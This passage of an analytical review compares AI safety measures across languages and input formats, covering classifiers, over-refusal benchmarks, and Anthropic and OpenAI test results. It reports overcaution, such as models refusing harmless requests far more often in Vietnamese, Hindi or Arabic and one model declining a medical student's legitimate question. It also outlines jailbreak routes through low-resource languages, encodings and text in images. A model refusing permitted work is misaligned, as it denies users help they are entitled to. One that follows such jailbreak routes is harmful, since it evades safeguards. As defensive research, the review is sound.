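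A cheaper option for developers of ordinary chat models is to add a prompt that makes the model check its own answer. Atil and colleagues tested such a prompt on six models in ten languages, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o's unsafe rate was between 3% and 8% depending on the language, and the prompt cut it to 0.5% or less in all ten.

The prompt had unpredictable effects on smaller models. According to the published percentage changes, the unsafe rate of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 17% to 3% in Swahili but rose from 11.5% to 27.5% in English. The unsafe rate of Llama-3.1-70B fell in both English (from 13.5% to 6.5%) and Bengali (from 38% to 29.5%), but remained much higher in Bengali. Atil and colleagues found that, in general, languages with high unsafe rates improved more in absolute terms but still ended up with higher rates. They suggest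 that stronger models benefit more because they follow instructions better. The test used only harmful requests, so it does not show how often the prompt made models refuse harmless ones.

### Classifiers trained on generated examples

A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and extend the safety classifiers around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how to train them almost entirely on synthetic data. The researchers started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, focused on chemical and other weapons capable of causing mass casualties. A language model generated requests and replies for each category, then reworded them, translated them into other languages and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. The constitution also covered harmless material on related subjects, such as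 ordinary chemistry, so that the classifiers would learn to distinguish it from forbidden content.

One classifier screened the user's input. Another read the reply as the model produced it and could stop it partway through. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The share of real user traffic refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. Hired red-teamers had earlier spent more than 3,000 hours on a stricter prototype without finding a single jailbreak that worked on all the test questions. In a later public trial of an improved version, a participant found such a jailbreak.

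Synthetic data makes it easier to cover another language or code. When a new kind of input appears, the developer can transform the existing examples and retrain the classifier, which is much faster than retraining the main model. But the classifier must still be able to read the input, which is the problem of parity that Wei and colleagues raised, and the quality of its translated examples depends on the translator. The 0.38-point rise in refusals is an average over all traffic, most of which is probably not in low-resource languages, so refusals in Zulu could have risen sharply with little effect on the average.

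A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), addressed a weakness in screening replies separately from requests. A reply that uses code words or an encoding may look harmless unless the classifier also sees the request that set it up. The new classifier therefore reads the whole exchange. To save computing power, a lightweight first stage screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more. The system includes a probe on the main model's activations, similar in principle to those in *Minionese*. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of production traffic.

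A probe on the main model's activations partly achieves parity, because it uses the information the model has already extracted from the text. It should therefore be weakest in languages where the activations contain little information about harm.

The choice of training examples also matters for simpler classifiers. Atil and colleagues trained small classifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's replies to plain harmful requests. Although the training data contained no jailbreaks, the classifiers recognised unsafe replies to jailbreaks fairly well, even when the replies came from other models. They did much worse on other models' replies to plain requests. The best version caught 89% of the unsafe replies to these requests, but 45% of the replies it flagged were acceptable.

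### Turning an input back into plain text

A developer can convert images and codes into plain text before they reach a classifier, instead of teaching the classifier to read them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Blind, Not Weak* and measured what each step contributed. They used five open classifiers to protect two open vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, against eleven kinds of encoded text and images.

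The system has up to three steps. The vision-language model transcribes any text in the image and briefly describes the rest. It then restates the whole request in plain language without answering it, and the classifier screens this restatement. In the fullest version, the classifier also screens the text from before the restatement, and blocks the request if either text looks harmful.

Transcription made the biggest difference for images. Four of the five classifiers accepted only text, so they blocked none of the harmful requests that arrived as images. With a transcription, they correctly blocked most of them, between 67% and 90%. The fifth could already process images, and transcription raised its block rate by only 17 percentage points.

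The same step increased over-refusal far more for WildGuard than for LlamaGuard-3. LlamaGuard-3 gained 70 points against harmful images and blocked 9 points more of the harmless ones, while WildGuard gained 84 points and blocked 69 points more of the harmless ones. Researchers designed these harmless requests to look dangerous, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals, but the comparison between the classifiers is fair.

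Restating the request sometimes removed details that would have triggered the classifier. The raw transcription kept about 80% of the important words in the original request, while the restatement kept about 40%. LlamaGuard-3 blocked 94% of one set of harmful requests written as computer code, but only 21% after the model restated them in prose.

The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL as percentages. An attack on one of the 100 harmful requests counts as successful if any of the eleven methods worked. Refusals of harmless requests were measured on the deliberately difficult set.

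| Classifier | Attacks: classifier only | Attacks: with restatement | Attacks: both versions screened | Harmless refused: classifier only | Harmless refused: with restatement | Harmless refused: both versions screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77 | 68 | 43 | 48.2 | 62.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 | 68 | 50 | 49.3 | 62.0 | 83.2 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84 | 71 | 63 | 65.2 | 59.2 | 84.7 |
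| LlamaGuard-3 | 66 | 78 | 49 | 29.0 | 33.2 | 35.5 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 | 81 | 58 | 44.3 | 47.2 | 61.8 |

With no classifier, attackers succeeded on 89% of the harmful requests and the model refused 25.8% of the harmless ones. Screening both versions reduced successful attacks with every classifier, but no combination lowered the attack success rate to 40% without raising refusals of harmless requests to 70% or more. Adding a second defence, which paraphrases the input several times and takes a vote, lowered attack success to 30% in one test, but refusals of the difficult harmless requests stayed at 84%.

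Attack success remained high because different methods worked on different requests. The average success rate of a single method was about a quarter of the combined rate. Transcription nearly eliminated some kinds of image attack, but an attacker who could choose among eleven methods still succeeded with another.

Zhang and colleagues tested only small open models and classifiers that screen inputs. A second classifier on the replies might have caught many of the remaining attacks. They also did not test attacks in ordinary foreign languages. The equivalent repair for those attacks would be to translate each message into English before screening it, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Ifebi and colleagues translated replies into English before classifying them because their classifier was less reliable in other languages. Atil and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and found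 in preliminary tests that it was more accurate without translation. If a classifier already works well in many languages, translation errors may outweigh the benefit of screening in English.

### What over-refusal costs in different languages

A fix that makes a model safer in Vietnamese may also make it less useful to Vietnamese speakers. Yoon and colleagues measured this with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They tested four large open models and a copy of each with the refusal direction removed from its weights, to approximate the model without safety training.

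The hardest of their three test sets, OR-Bench-Hard, consists of harmless requests close to the boundary. These are the percentages of 100 such requests that the original models refused:

| Language | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B (reasoning mode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22 | 12 | 10 | 17 |
| Chinese | 37 | 25 | 10 | 22 |
| French | 46 | 23 | 33 | 15 |
| Vietnamese | 53 | 26 | 19 | 16 |
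| Arabic | 46 | 25 | 14 | 14 |
| Korean | 33 | 25 | 11 | 9 |
| Thai | 41 | 16 | 7 | 10 |
| Ukrainian | 52 | 39 | 19 | 9 |

Google's Gemma-3 refused 22% of the harmless requests in English and 53% in Vietnamese. The copy without the refusal direction refused none in either language, so the difference comes from the safety behaviour and not from trouble understanding Vietnamese. Some of the requests are arguably not harmless (one asks how people made explosives in past conflicts), but that cannot explain the difference between languages, because the requests were translations of one another. With only 100 requests per language, differences of a few percentage points mean little.

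Even when the model does answer, many users get a less helpful response. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether each original model or its altered copy gave the more helpful answer. They call the copy's win rate the model's "Safety Cost". Averaged over three test sets and five languages, this rate was 19.3 percentage points higher than in English for Gemma-3 and 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5. On two of the three sets, refusals explained little of the difference. The original models more often left out practical detail or covered less of the question.

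The name "Safety Cost" is slightly misleading, because Gemma-3's original version usually beat the copy. The copy won only about 17.5% of comparisons in English and 37% in the other languages, whereas equally helpful versions would each win about half. Removing the refusal direction had probably damaged the copy in other ways. This damage was similar across languages on ordinary tests, so the comparison between languages is still informative. For everyday requests with nothing sensitive in them, the extra Safety Cost outside English fell to 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5.

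Response length also accounted for part of the gap, which shrank to 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and 8.0 for Qwen2.5 among answers of similar length.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* concludes that models consistently refuse more borderline harmless requests in other languages than in English, but its own results are more varied. The average difference was close to zero for Llama-3.3, and Qwen3's refusal rate averaged about 10 points lower in other languages than in English. Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's result to safety training that fails to take effect outside English, but their unsafe rates on MultiJail give only limited support for this. Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of requests in both English and Thai, 7.0% in Arabic, 3.5% in Chinese and 10.2% in Korean, the only language where it did clearly worse than in English. In Thai, it refused fewer borderline harmless requests than in English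 without giving more unsafe answers, although the refusal figures come from its reasoning mode and the unsafe rates may not.

Gemma-3 did worse on both measures in Vietnamese than in English. It refused more than twice as many borderline requests, and its unsafe rate was 8.3%, compared with 5.4% in English. This suggests that its refusals in Vietnamese matched the actual harm in a request less closely, so making the model stricter would be the wrong fix.

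A filter that blocks anything unfamiliar stops jailbreaks in Zulu, but it also refuses the ordinary questions that nearly all Zulu-language users ask. The attack success rate doesn't count these refusals, so it can't show on its own whether the filter is an improvement.

Less extreme filters have a version of this problem when they understand a language poorly. A classifier usually gives each message a score and blocks those above a threshold. If it cannot distinguish harmful from harmless messages in a language at all, both get similar scores, and any threshold that blocks 90% of the harmful messages also blocks about 90% of the harmless ones. Developers then need to improve the classifier's understanding of the language, because changing the threshold only changes how many of both it blocks.

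When harmful requests are rare, even a fairly good classifier blocks mostly harmless messages. If 100 of 100,000 messages in a language are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest stops 90 harmful messages and 4,995 harmless ones. About 98% of the messages it blocks are therefore harmless. If it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages in English and 5% in Zulu, a harmless question is five times as likely to be blocked in Zulu.

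Developers can reasonably block many codes entirely. Few people need to converse with a chatbot in the Caesar cipher, and anyone who gets a refusal can retype the question normally. Blocking Base64 is harder to justify because programmers use it for legitimate work, and a ban on text in images would stop people from asking about a letter or a street sign. Blocking a language would do the most harm to people who speak no other language the model handles well, because they can't rephrase the question in English and may have the fewest other ways to find an answer.

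## What developers did about languages

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that it had built and tested GPT-4's safety measures mainly in English. By late 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic included other languages in their standard pre-release tests. Anthropic names its test languages and has published separate results for each, while OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) refers only to "multiple languages". Google, Meta and the Chinese developers may do more or less than either company.

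### Anthropic's test languages

In November 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic began translating the requests in its standard single-request tests from English into Arabic, French, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Some of the requests clearly violate its usage policy, and others are harmless but touch on a sensitive subject. Anthropic chose widely spoken languages with a variety of scripts, writing directions and sentence structures, and it planned to add more over time. Its explanation of the choice does not mention the outside research on jailbreaks in other languages.

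Using the same requests in every language makes the results comparable. But a translated English request only tests whether the model still refuses it in another language, not whether the model recognises a slur or conspiracy theory that circulates only among Arabic speakers.

None of these is a low-resource language, the kind in which outsiders had found the worst failures. In 2023, testing GPT-4 only in widely spoken languages would have revealed a small problem and missed the much larger one in Zulu.

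Claude Opus 4.5's unsafe rate on the harmful requests ranged from 0.10% in French to 0.41% in English. Anthropic also ran the new test on three models it had already released. The oldest, Claude Opus 4.1, had unsafe rates of 1.24% in English, 1.48% in Korean and less than 0.8% in the other four languages. So its refusals already worked in all six languages before Anthropic added five of them to this test. Either the refusals had carried over from English or Anthropic's safety training had included the other languages.

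In February 2026, Anthropic added Hindi, which it chose because it is the most widely spoken Indic language, and a new set of questions about high-yield explosives. The next table shows the percentage of unsafe responses, calculated by subtracting Anthropic's published percentage of harmless responses from 100.

| Language | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89 | 0.52 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
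| Arabic | 0.13 | 0.18 | 1.81 | 1.21 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 0.34 | 2.66 | 1.61 |
| French | 0.28 | 0.18 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| Hindi | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2.08 | 1.61 |
| Korean | 0.28 | 0.36 | 2.91 | 1.64 |
| Russian | 0.39 | 0.41 | 1.96 | 1.05 |

Anthropic described the differences between languages as minimal for the two Opus models. They are small in percentage points, although Opus 4.6 failed almost seven times as often in English as in Arabic. The smaller, cheaper Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 showed a different pattern. Sonnet 4.5 failed twice as often in Korean as in English, and the November results had shown a similar gap (1.92% against 0.69%). An English-only test would have made the Opus models look slightly worse than they were across the seven languages, and Sonnet 4.5 slightly better.

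Anthropic gives error margins only for all seven languages together, at 0.05 percentage points for Opus 4.6 and 0.11 for Sonnet 4.5. A single language has about a seventh of the data, so its margin is roughly $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$ times as wide, or about 0.1 points for Opus 4.6 and 0.3 for Sonnet 4.5. The differences between English and Arabic for Opus 4.6 and between English and Korean for Sonnet 4.5 are much larger than these margins, but the difference between English and French for Sonnet 4.5 is not.

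Anthropic added Hindi to its test after releasing Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so their Hindi results are a small check on whether safety extends to languages outside the test. None of the three did worst in Hindi, and Opus 4.5 had its lowest unsafe rate there. This is mildly encouraging for other widely spoken languages, but a weak basis for predictions about Zulu or Yoruba, which have far less training text.

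### More caution in Arabic and Hindi

Anthropic also published over-refusal rates by language. These are the percentages of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that each model refused in the February test:

| Language | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Arabic | 1.09 | 1.35 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
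| French | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Hindi | 1.06 | 1.49 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Korean | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Russian | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

All of these rates are low, but Opus 4.5 refused harmless requests almost seven times as often in Hindi as in English. Anthropic noted that Opus 4.6 refused them more often in Arabic, Hindi and Korean, and suggested that the model balances caution slightly differently in some languages. It added that the test of harmful requests showed no such difference between languages.

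Across the two tables, the Opus models nevertheless tended to have higher over-refusal rates in languages where their unsafe rates were lower. Arabic and Hindi had the highest over-refusal rates and were among the languages with the lowest unsafe rates, while English and Russian had the lowest over-refusal rates and the highest unsafe rates. The most likely explanation is that these models were more cautious about all sensitive requests in Arabic and Hindi, whether harmful or not. If so, their lower unsafe rates in those languages don't show that they were better at recognising harm.

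Haiku 4.5 did worse on both measures in Chinese, Hindi and Korean than in English. It seems to have distinguished harmful from harmless requests a little less well in those languages, as Gemma-3 did in Vietnamese in Yoon and colleagues' test. More caution can't explain Haiku 4.5's results, because it would have lowered the unsafe rate.

The size of the over-refusal gap depends heavily on the questions. In November, Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 refused 0.17% of harmless requests in both English and Korean. On the revised set three months later, the same model refused 0.22% in English and 0.92% in Korean. Its rate in Arabic rose from 0.32% to 1.35%. The new questions about explosives may account for much of the increase, because Anthropic found Opus 4.6 more cautious on that subject than on others. Anthropic did not publish results by topic and language together, so outsiders cannot tell whether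 these models refuse legitimate questions about explosives more often in Arabic than in English.

### Harder tests, in English only

By February 2026, most recent Claude models scored close to 100% on the standard tests, so the models were hard to tell apart. Anthropic therefore had a model write 140,000 harder requests, compared with 6,000 handwritten ones in the standard set. The harmful requests had less obvious intent, and the harmless ones included long justifications or academic settings. Anthropic ran this experimental test only in English.

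Some models refused the harder harmless requests much more often than the standard ones. Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04% of the standard harmless requests in English and 8.50% of the harder ones. Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 0.04% to 6.01%, while Opus 4.6's fell from 0.37% to 0.04%. Sonnet 4.5 had treated elaborate background information as a possible attempt to deceive it. In one example, a user who claimed to be a medical student and described a hospital placement at length asked for common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 declined, while Opus 4.6 answered.

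Sonnet 4.5 had therefore ranked among the least restrictive models on the standard test, even though it was the most restrictive of the four on harder questions. The by-language results come from the same standard test, so the differences between languages, which were small there, may be larger on difficult requests. Anthropic's harder test existed only in English, so it could not show whether any Claude model is much more restrictive in some languages, as Gemma-3 was.

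The harder harmful requests made less difference. Opus 4.6's unsafe rate on them was 0.82% in English, slightly below its 0.89% in English on the standard test. Anthropic wrote that the model failed to refuse more often than in the standard test, but it was comparing the English-only result with the standard test's average across seven languages, 0.36%.

### Seven languages in one figure

*Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences across the same seven languages. The model refused 0.06% of harmless requests, and the rate was close to zero in every language. Most of its failures concerned illegal drugs, a topic Anthropic had just added.

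Two later Anthropic cards, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, confirm the list of languages. Both describe tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian across 16 policy areas, but their main results for harmful and harmless requests combine all seven languages into one rate. The table gives these rates in percent, for the model on its own and for the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds standing instructions (a system prompt).

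| Model and setting | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, model alone | 3.66 | 0.09 |
| Opus 5, claude.ai | 1.46 | 0.47 |
| Fable 5.1, model alone | 5.33 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The unsafe rates are higher than those from February, but the tests changed in between. Anthropic attributes much of Fable 5.1's rate to answers about illegal drugs in which the model refused the explicit request but then gave practical detail meant to reduce harm. Anthropic deliberately grades many such answers as failures. This explanation doesn't show whether the failures were spread evenly across languages.

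A combined rate still puts a limit on how bad any one language can be. If each of $k$ languages contributes the same number of requests and the combined rate is $\bar{r}$, the rate $r_j$ in any single language cannot exceed

$$r_j \leq k\,\bar{r}$$

and it reaches that limit only if every failure occurred in that one language. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1's unsafe rate was therefore at most about 3.3% in any of the seven. For the model alone, the limit is 37%, which rules out very little. Businesses that build on the model without Anthropic's system prompt get that second version, and the published figure doesn't tell them whether it is equally safe in Hindi and in French.

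By the same reasoning, Opus 5 alone refused at most 0.63% of the harmless requests in any language, and Fable 5.1 refused none. The extra refusals seen in Arabic and Hindi in February had shrunk or disappeared on this test, but Anthropic had updated the requests, and the harder ones might still reveal a difference.

Anthropic also tested single requests about child safety, suicide and self-harm in the seven languages. In all seven, Opus 5 responded harmlessly to every harmful request about child safety. When requests indicated a risk of suicide or self-harm, it responded harmlessly 99.28% of the time as a model alone and 100% of the time on claude.ai. Deng and colleagues had found that ChatGPT gave unsafe answers about self-harm in Thai and Swahili, which Anthropic's test did not include.

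Longer conversations were much harder. When another Claude model played a user at risk of suicide or self-harm over several messages, Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout in 69% of conversations on its own and 90% on claude.ai. Anthropic does not mention the language of these simulations in its description of them. The simulated user follows a written persona, so a model could probably play the same user in Korean or Hindi with little extra work by Anthropic's staff.

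Anthropic (2026) summarises the cards for two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, on its Transparency Hub. The summaries cover a few selected safety results, none broken down by language, and refer readers to the full cards for the rest.

### Ability in Swahili and Yoruba

Anthropic measures its models' capabilities in many more languages than the seven in these safety tests. Its guide for developers, *Multilingual support*, gives results for 15 of the 42 languages in Global-MMLU, a translated set of exam questions. Each score is a percentage of the same model's score in English. The table shows a selection of these results. Its second column refers to the safety tests in the cards from February to September 2026, which predate the models in the table.

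| Language | Among the seven safety languages | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | yes | 99.6 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 96.6 |
| Hindi | yes | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 96.6 |
| Korean | yes | 99.6 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 97.0 |
| Bengali | no | 99.2 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 95.4 |
| Swahili | no | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Yoruba | no | 98.5 | 96.3 | 93.6 | 87.0 |

Nine of the 15 languages are not among the seven, including Spanish, Portuguese, German, Japanese and the three in the table. Russian is among the seven but has no ability score in the guide. Spanish is probably a minor concern, since Claude's refusals carry over well to French. Swahili and Yoruba are a bigger concern, because earlier researchers found some of the largest failures in languages with little training text.

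These scores weaken two of the reasons to think such failures matter little: that a model's answers in these languages are too poor to be useful, and that it often can't understand the requests. A model that answers exam questions almost as well in Yoruba as in English can evidently read Yoruba. It may still be worse at writing long, precise instructions in Yoruba, which an exam doesn't test. Anthropic also ran the models at their highest reasoning effort, so they may do worse in everyday use.

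Good comprehension may also make the models safer. A model that understands Yoruba nearly as well as English is more likely to recognise a harmful request than the small open models that Ifebi and colleagues tested, and its training to refuse may then carry over to Yoruba. Ability scores cannot show which effect is stronger. Anthropic could find out by translating its existing test requests into Yoruba and rerunning the test.

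The uncertainty is greater for small models. Haiku 5.5's score in Yoruba is 13% below its score in English, while Fable 5.2's is 1.5% below. The smaller models were also the ones that did worse outside English in the February safety results. Haiku 5.5 is much newer than those models and may not share their weakness, but it is the model for which good results in English are the weakest evidence of good results in Yoruba.

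Anthropic advises developers to test Claude in whichever languages their product needs. This is sensible for checking the quality of answers, but to test safety, a small company serving Swahili speakers would have to write or translate its own harmful requests, even though Anthropic already has a set. Anthropic's safety test covered one more language in September 2026 than in November 2025.

### OpenAI's unnamed languages

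OpenAI described two sets of requests for forbidden content in its GPT-5 system card. GPT-5 and its recent predecessors scored close to perfectly on the older set, so OpenAI planned to stop publishing it. The newer set, called Production Benchmarks, consists of harder, multi-turn conversations modelled on how people use its products. Both sets cover more than one language, but OpenAI did not specify in its description which languages or how many.

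A test modelled on actual use has advantages over Anthropic's translated requests because it can include the way people really write in a language, with its slang and local subjects, and it covers long conversations. But if OpenAI kept languages in roughly the same proportions as in ChatGPT use, a language with few users would barely affect the overall result.

OpenAI reports the results by type of content, such as threatening hate speech or advice on violent crime. Language models graded the replies. On the harder set, OpenAI's earlier model o4-mini scored 0.724 on threatening hate speech, which means that more than a quarter of the graded replies were unsafe. The main non-reasoning version of GPT-5 performed similarly to o4-mini and significantly worse than GPT-4o. A breakdown by language would have been informative, given how many replies failed.

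The card also reports a jailbreak test, in which OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests. The reasoning version of GPT-5 avoided unsafe replies at least 99.5% of the time in each of four categories, and the non-reasoning version between 93.4% and 97.8%. OpenAI adapted the test from StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues introduced in the paper that criticised the Scots Gaelic result. The test's description does not list the jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's version includes translated requests.

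OpenAI also changed its safety training for GPT-5. It had trained earlier models either to help fully or to refuse, depending on the request. It trained GPT-5 with "safe-completions," a method that rewards the most helpful answer that stays within OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI introduced the method for requests with unclear intent or with both legitimate and dangerous uses. It might also help in other languages, because a model that misclassifies an unfamiliar request could still detect that its answer was becoming dangerous. OpenAI does not claim this, and the model would still have to detect harmful content in the language of its answer.

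### Training data, classifiers and red teams

Test results in seven languages do not show which languages a developer used in a model's safety training. Anthropic describes Opus 5's training data as a mix of public, private and synthetic material, and says the model usually replies in the user's language, with quality that varies by language. It also hires workers through outside platforms to compare answers, evaluate safety and try to make the models misbehave. Anthropic does not specify languages for the safety training or for these workers in its description. OpenAI also names no languages in its description of GPT-5's training data.

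OpenAI also uses safety classifiers to help keep harmful material out of its training data. A classifier that covers some languages poorly could therefore affect what the model learns. The card does not give the classifiers' accuracy by language.

The Claude results for harmful requests don't measure how well classifiers work, because Anthropic ran those tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. It tested the safeguards separately, mostly on requests for help with cyberattacks. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports the share of harmful examples that its classifiers flagged, but not which languages the examples were in. It had earlier trained its Constitutional Classifiers partly on translated examples, so it may well have covered several languages for Fable 5.1 too.

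The card also does not record whether outside red teams attacked Fable 5.1 in a language other than English. One firm spent about 74 hours on the model and sent over 6,500 requests, and another ran more than 6,700 prompts. A third used an automated attacker, which obtained useful information for two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. A low-resource language would be an obvious thing for a red team to try, so the testers may have done so without Anthropic reporting it.

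Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with laws and codes that apply to its most capable models, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic describes this framework as procedures for assessing and reducing systemic risks. The seven-language tests measure whether the model follows Anthropic's own usage policy, and the card does not link the choice of languages to any legal requirement.

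## What developers did about images and encoded text

OpenAI knew in 2023 that harmful requests could reach its vision-language model through pictures. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (25 September 2023) describes tests with harmful words in an image and with ordinary pictures that supply part of the meaning. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench tested the same two methods later that year, mainly on open models. OpenAI still publishes image safety scores, but with less detail about what the images contain, and its jailbreak results include no separate figure for encoded text. OpenAI's results don't show how well Anthropic's and Google's models, which also accept images, resist these attacks.

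### GPT-4V's safeguards

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 and began giving outsiders access in March 2023, about six months before the wider release. To test it, the company turned many known text jailbreaks into screenshots. It also took the harmful requests it had used to test GPT-4 and replaced up to two words in each with pictures, so that a photograph of a knife might stand for a violent verb. Reusing old requests was a good design because any additional failures would come mainly from the change of format rather than harder questions.

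The screenshots mattered because programs that search text for signs of a jailbreak can't find them in a picture. OpenAI relied on several safeguards:

- **Training examples.** GPT-4 picked out the most harmful phrases in existing text examples, OpenAI replaced them with images from the web, and people removed the poor matches. The new examples taught the model to refuse requests whose text and picture were each harmless alone.
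- **A text reader.** An optical character recognition (OCR) tool extracted any words from an image, and OpenAI scored them with its moderation system, as it did typed text.
- **Existing filters.** OpenAI's classifiers continued to monitor typed inputs and the model's replies, and the company checked uploads for explicit images.

After the extra training, the model refused requests for illicit advice 97.2% of the time. The model and the separate safeguards together reached a 100% refusal rate on screenshots of harmful text requests, which was OpenAI's internal target.

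Gong and colleagues later got past these safeguards with pictures of text, succeeding most often with a variant designed to evade the text reader. Their results show that a perfect score on screenshots of known requests didn't guarantee that the safeguards would block text presented differently. The results don't contradict OpenAI's, because Gong and colleagues allowed several attempts per question and included topics such as legal advice.

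OpenAI's description of the text reader doesn't specify which languages or scripts it could handle. The defenses against a photographed request in Zulu would have been the text reader, the moderation system and the model's refusal training, each of which might have covered Zulu poorly.

OpenAI also cited Qi and colleagues as an example of placing a jailbreak's reasoning in an image, though their images contained no readable reasoning, only pixel values that a computer search had adjusted. OpenAI's list of evaluations includes no test of such images. This probably mattered little for a model with secret weights, since Schaeffer and colleagues later found that images optimized against one model rarely work on others.

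Outside experts found a different weakness when they tested GPT-4V for OpenAI. The model usually refused to write about a well-known hate group when a user named it, but sometimes failed to refuse when the names or symbols were less well known. It could also write songs or poems praising hate figures if a user showed it a picture without naming them. In one example, it explained the historical meaning of a medieval cross but missed its current use by hate groups in the United States. Training on more examples of refusals would not help a model that doesn't recognise what it is looking at, just as it may not help one that can barely read Yoruba. OpenAI added refusals for some obviously harmful cases but acknowledged that it had not covered them all.

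OpenAI could not simply make GPT-4V refuse more images, because Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for people who are blind or have low vision, was using it to describe users' photographs. By September 2023, its 16,000 test users were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. OpenAI restricted descriptions of people's faces for privacy and fairness reasons, and called its refusals for images of people "fairly broad but imperfect". Many of the test users wanted faces described, so much of the harm from over-refusal fell on blind users.

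### Near-perfect image scores

By the time it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI had a standard image test. It first used the test for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online. The test consists of forbidden requests that combine text and an image, and it measures how often the model's output is not unsafe. OpenAI has repeated the test for later models and reported results in the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

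The next table gives unsafe rates in percent, calculated by subtracting OpenAI's scores from 100%. GPT-5.1 Thinking appears twice because its scores changed between the two documents. Sol, Terra and Luna are the large, medium and small versions of GPT-5.6. A dash means OpenAI published no score in that category.

| Model | Hate | Extremism | Self-harm | Erotic content | Illicit advice | Attack planning |
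|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, Nov. 2025 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, July 2026 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | – | – |
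| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | – | – |

These rates are low, but the test seems to consist of ordinary forbidden requests rather than jailbreaks. For the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI also ran the same models on a text jailbreak test. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant gave unsafe replies to 31.7% of the text jailbreaks but to no more than 1.8% of the image requests in any category. If the image test had contained comparably strong attacks, the model should have done much worse on it.

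OpenAI's descriptions of the image test also don't specify whether the picture is offensive in itself, supplies a missing word or contains a written request. In 2023, readers could tell that OpenAI had tried screenshots of jailbreaks. The scores from 2025 and 2026 don't show whether a model resists text in images, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the test consists of such text.

The July 2026 table omits two categories, attack planning and illicit advice, which makes this harder. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, all five models had an unsafe rate of zero for attack planning, so the category no longer distinguished between them. That would be a fair reason to drop it. Rates for illicit advice ranged from 0% to 2.0%. OpenAI's 97.2% figure in 2023 was also for illicit advice, and it was one of the areas in which FigStep had worked well. Without that category, the published scores no longer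 show how often a model explains how to commit a crime when part of the request is an image.

The scores are also a poor measure of progress. The unsafe rate, averaged over the four categories in the July table, is 1.3% for both GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. Either OpenAI's models did not become safer with images between those versions, or the test is too easy to show the improvement.

Random variation is part of the problem. If a model gives unsafe replies at a rate $p$ and the test contains $n$ independent requests, the margin of error is about

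$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

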